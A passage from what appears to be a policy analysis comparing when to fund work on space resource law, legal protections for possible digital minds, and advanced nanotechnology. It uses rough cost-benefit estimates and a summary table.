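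The best output is a few short clauses, ready before the April 2027 session, and someone the delegates know to explain them. Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2021) reports that the United States saw no need for a comprehensive regime in 2021, so modest additions have a better chance than a new treaty. One clause could require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse think negotiators might not object to this, because few of them pay attention to the subject. Decisions about how to divide up other stars can then be left until AI advisors can help.

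### Legal protection for digital minds

AI systems have no legally protected rights by default. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses several ways to change that:

- **Negative rights** stop others from interfering. A digital mind could hold property, make contracts and sue people who harm it.
- **Design standards** limit which minds developers may create. A sentient system would have to be able to express its interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. The law could also ban simulations of living people without their consent.
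- **A right to exit** lets a digital mind leave certain conditions permanently. Anyone with a saved copy could restart it, so the law would also have to prohibit reloading a copy that had objected.

Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. Some researchers think the right kind of computation would be enough, while others think consciousness requires a living body. Asking the systems doesn't help much, because companies can profit from companions that seem to have feelings and from workers that deny having any. In its 2025 model specification, OpenAI instructed its models to treat the question as a matter of debate. That is a sensible answer, but it comes from company policy, so it reveals nothing about the model's experience.

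MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that regulation should not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious. For example, a legislature could apply a design standard to every model above a certain size. Even then, it would face questions with no precedent in human law, such as how to weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies.

#### How the matter could settle itself

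Some companies have started to make policy. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. This resembles a right to exit, but the user can immediately start a new conversation with the same model, so it falls well short of the permanent exit that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has argued instead for building AI that doesn't seem conscious.

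Some legislators want to rule out AI rights altogether. Utah barred AI from legal personhood in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems nonsentient. A legislature can repeal such a law, but by then companies may have built large businesses on unpaid digital workers. Company habits could also carry over to much more capable models through the kinds of inertia Tillman describes.

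#### What the formula gives

About half of the 0.56 comes from the 10% of cases in which a hard-to-reverse decision precedes good advice. The rest comes from the low quality of AI work on questions whose answers are hard to check, so people can still add something even when advice arrives in time.

The 10% matters most because it could be far too low. Someone who thinks company habits are already settling the matter might enter 40%, which raises the gain to 1.4. The commenter calebp, who expects AI to match people at philosophy, would set *q* at 1, which lowers the gain to 0.31. A critic who agrees with calebp and also thinks legislatures can reverse almost any early mistake might enter 2% and get 0.06. Before paying for all 20 years, a funder could therefore spend a few months finding out which early choices companies and legislatures would struggle to undo.

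#### Feedback, entrenchment and racing

A team may never get clear feedback on whether a protection helped anybody, since that depends on whether the system had experiences to protect. The team can still learn whether a rule works as written. It could ask a developer to let a model leave certain tasks, then check whether the model's choices stay the same when researchers reword the question. If the choices change, the exits are probably little evidence of a stable preference.

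People could cause harm on an enormous scale by denying protection to minds that can suffer, but they could also permanently lose power by giving property and political rights to systems that can copy themselves. Keeping the weights of retired models is attractive because it is cheap and leaves later generations free to decide. A right to own property is much harder to withdraw once AI systems are rich.

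Drawing attention to the subject carries little risk, but competition between countries could undermine protections for digital workers. A country that gives them rights may grow more slowly than one that doesn't, so costly protections would probably need an international agreement.

For now, the best output is research, published as competing draft laws that state the assumptions behind each provision. Small, reversible measures can go ahead at the same time. Decisions that would permanently give power to digital minds or permanently deny their interests should wait.

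### Advanced nanotechnology

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a form of nanotechnology called atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things by guiding individual reactive molecules into place. In principle, a machine of this kind could make almost any stable structure, including computer chips, targeted medicines and devices that repair cells. It could also make weapons, such as artificial viruses that the immune system can't fight. Some version of this is possible, since living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions.

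MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology for later because they expect it to arrive late. As with drug discovery, AI can probably supply most of what is missing. Diplomats are not close to signing a treaty on nanotechnology, and rules written now would have to govern machines whose design nobody knows yet.

They still want a few experts, because the technology could change the answer to other problems. An agreement to limit AI chips, for example, might depend on inspecting a small number of chip factories. If a desktop machine could print chips, the inspectors would no longer know where to look. Negotiators need somebody who can warn them when such a machine is becoming realistic.

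The formula supports having only a few experts. If there is a 1% chance that a decision comes before good advice, 20 researcher-years add only 0.03, but about a third of that comes from the first two years. At $165,000 a year, those two years would cost $330,000, enough to pay one person to work on the subject a day or two a week for several years.

The 1% is the most debatable guess. Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* set out the engineering case in 1992, titled a 2024 essay *AI Has Unblocked Progress toward Generative Nanotechnologies*. Someone who took that title literally might enter 10% instead, which would raise the gain to 0.31, about the same as the gain for digital minds if AI were good at philosophy.

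Some dangers could also come sooner through biology. In December 2024 a large group of scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. That problem has its own experts and timetable, so grouping it with molecular factories is no reason to defer it.

An expert can get feedback by listing laboratory results that would show that the technology is getting close, such as a working artificial version of the cell's protein-building machinery, and predicting when each will happen. The list should include only the results and dates, because detailed instructions for building a self-copying machine would be a serious attention hazard. If two of the results arrive years early, the funder should reconsider the decision to wait.

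### The three problems compared

| | Space resources | Digital minds | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgency** | High for the principles due in 2027, low for settling other stars | Moderate, and higher if company habits are already setting the rules | Low, except for mirror bacteria |
| **Reversibility** | Negotiators can revise principles only by consensus, and claims made under them may last | Stored weights keep options open, but deleted minds and granted powers may be impossible to recover | High for now, because no rules or industry exist |
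| **Feedback** | Good on the negotiations, with new drafts every few months; poor on long-run effects | Good on whether a rule works as written; almost none on whether it protects anyone | Moderate, from predicted laboratory results |
| **Best output** | Short clauses with a review trigger, and people whom delegates know | Research, rival draft laws and cheap reversible measures | One or two part-time experts with a list of warning signs |
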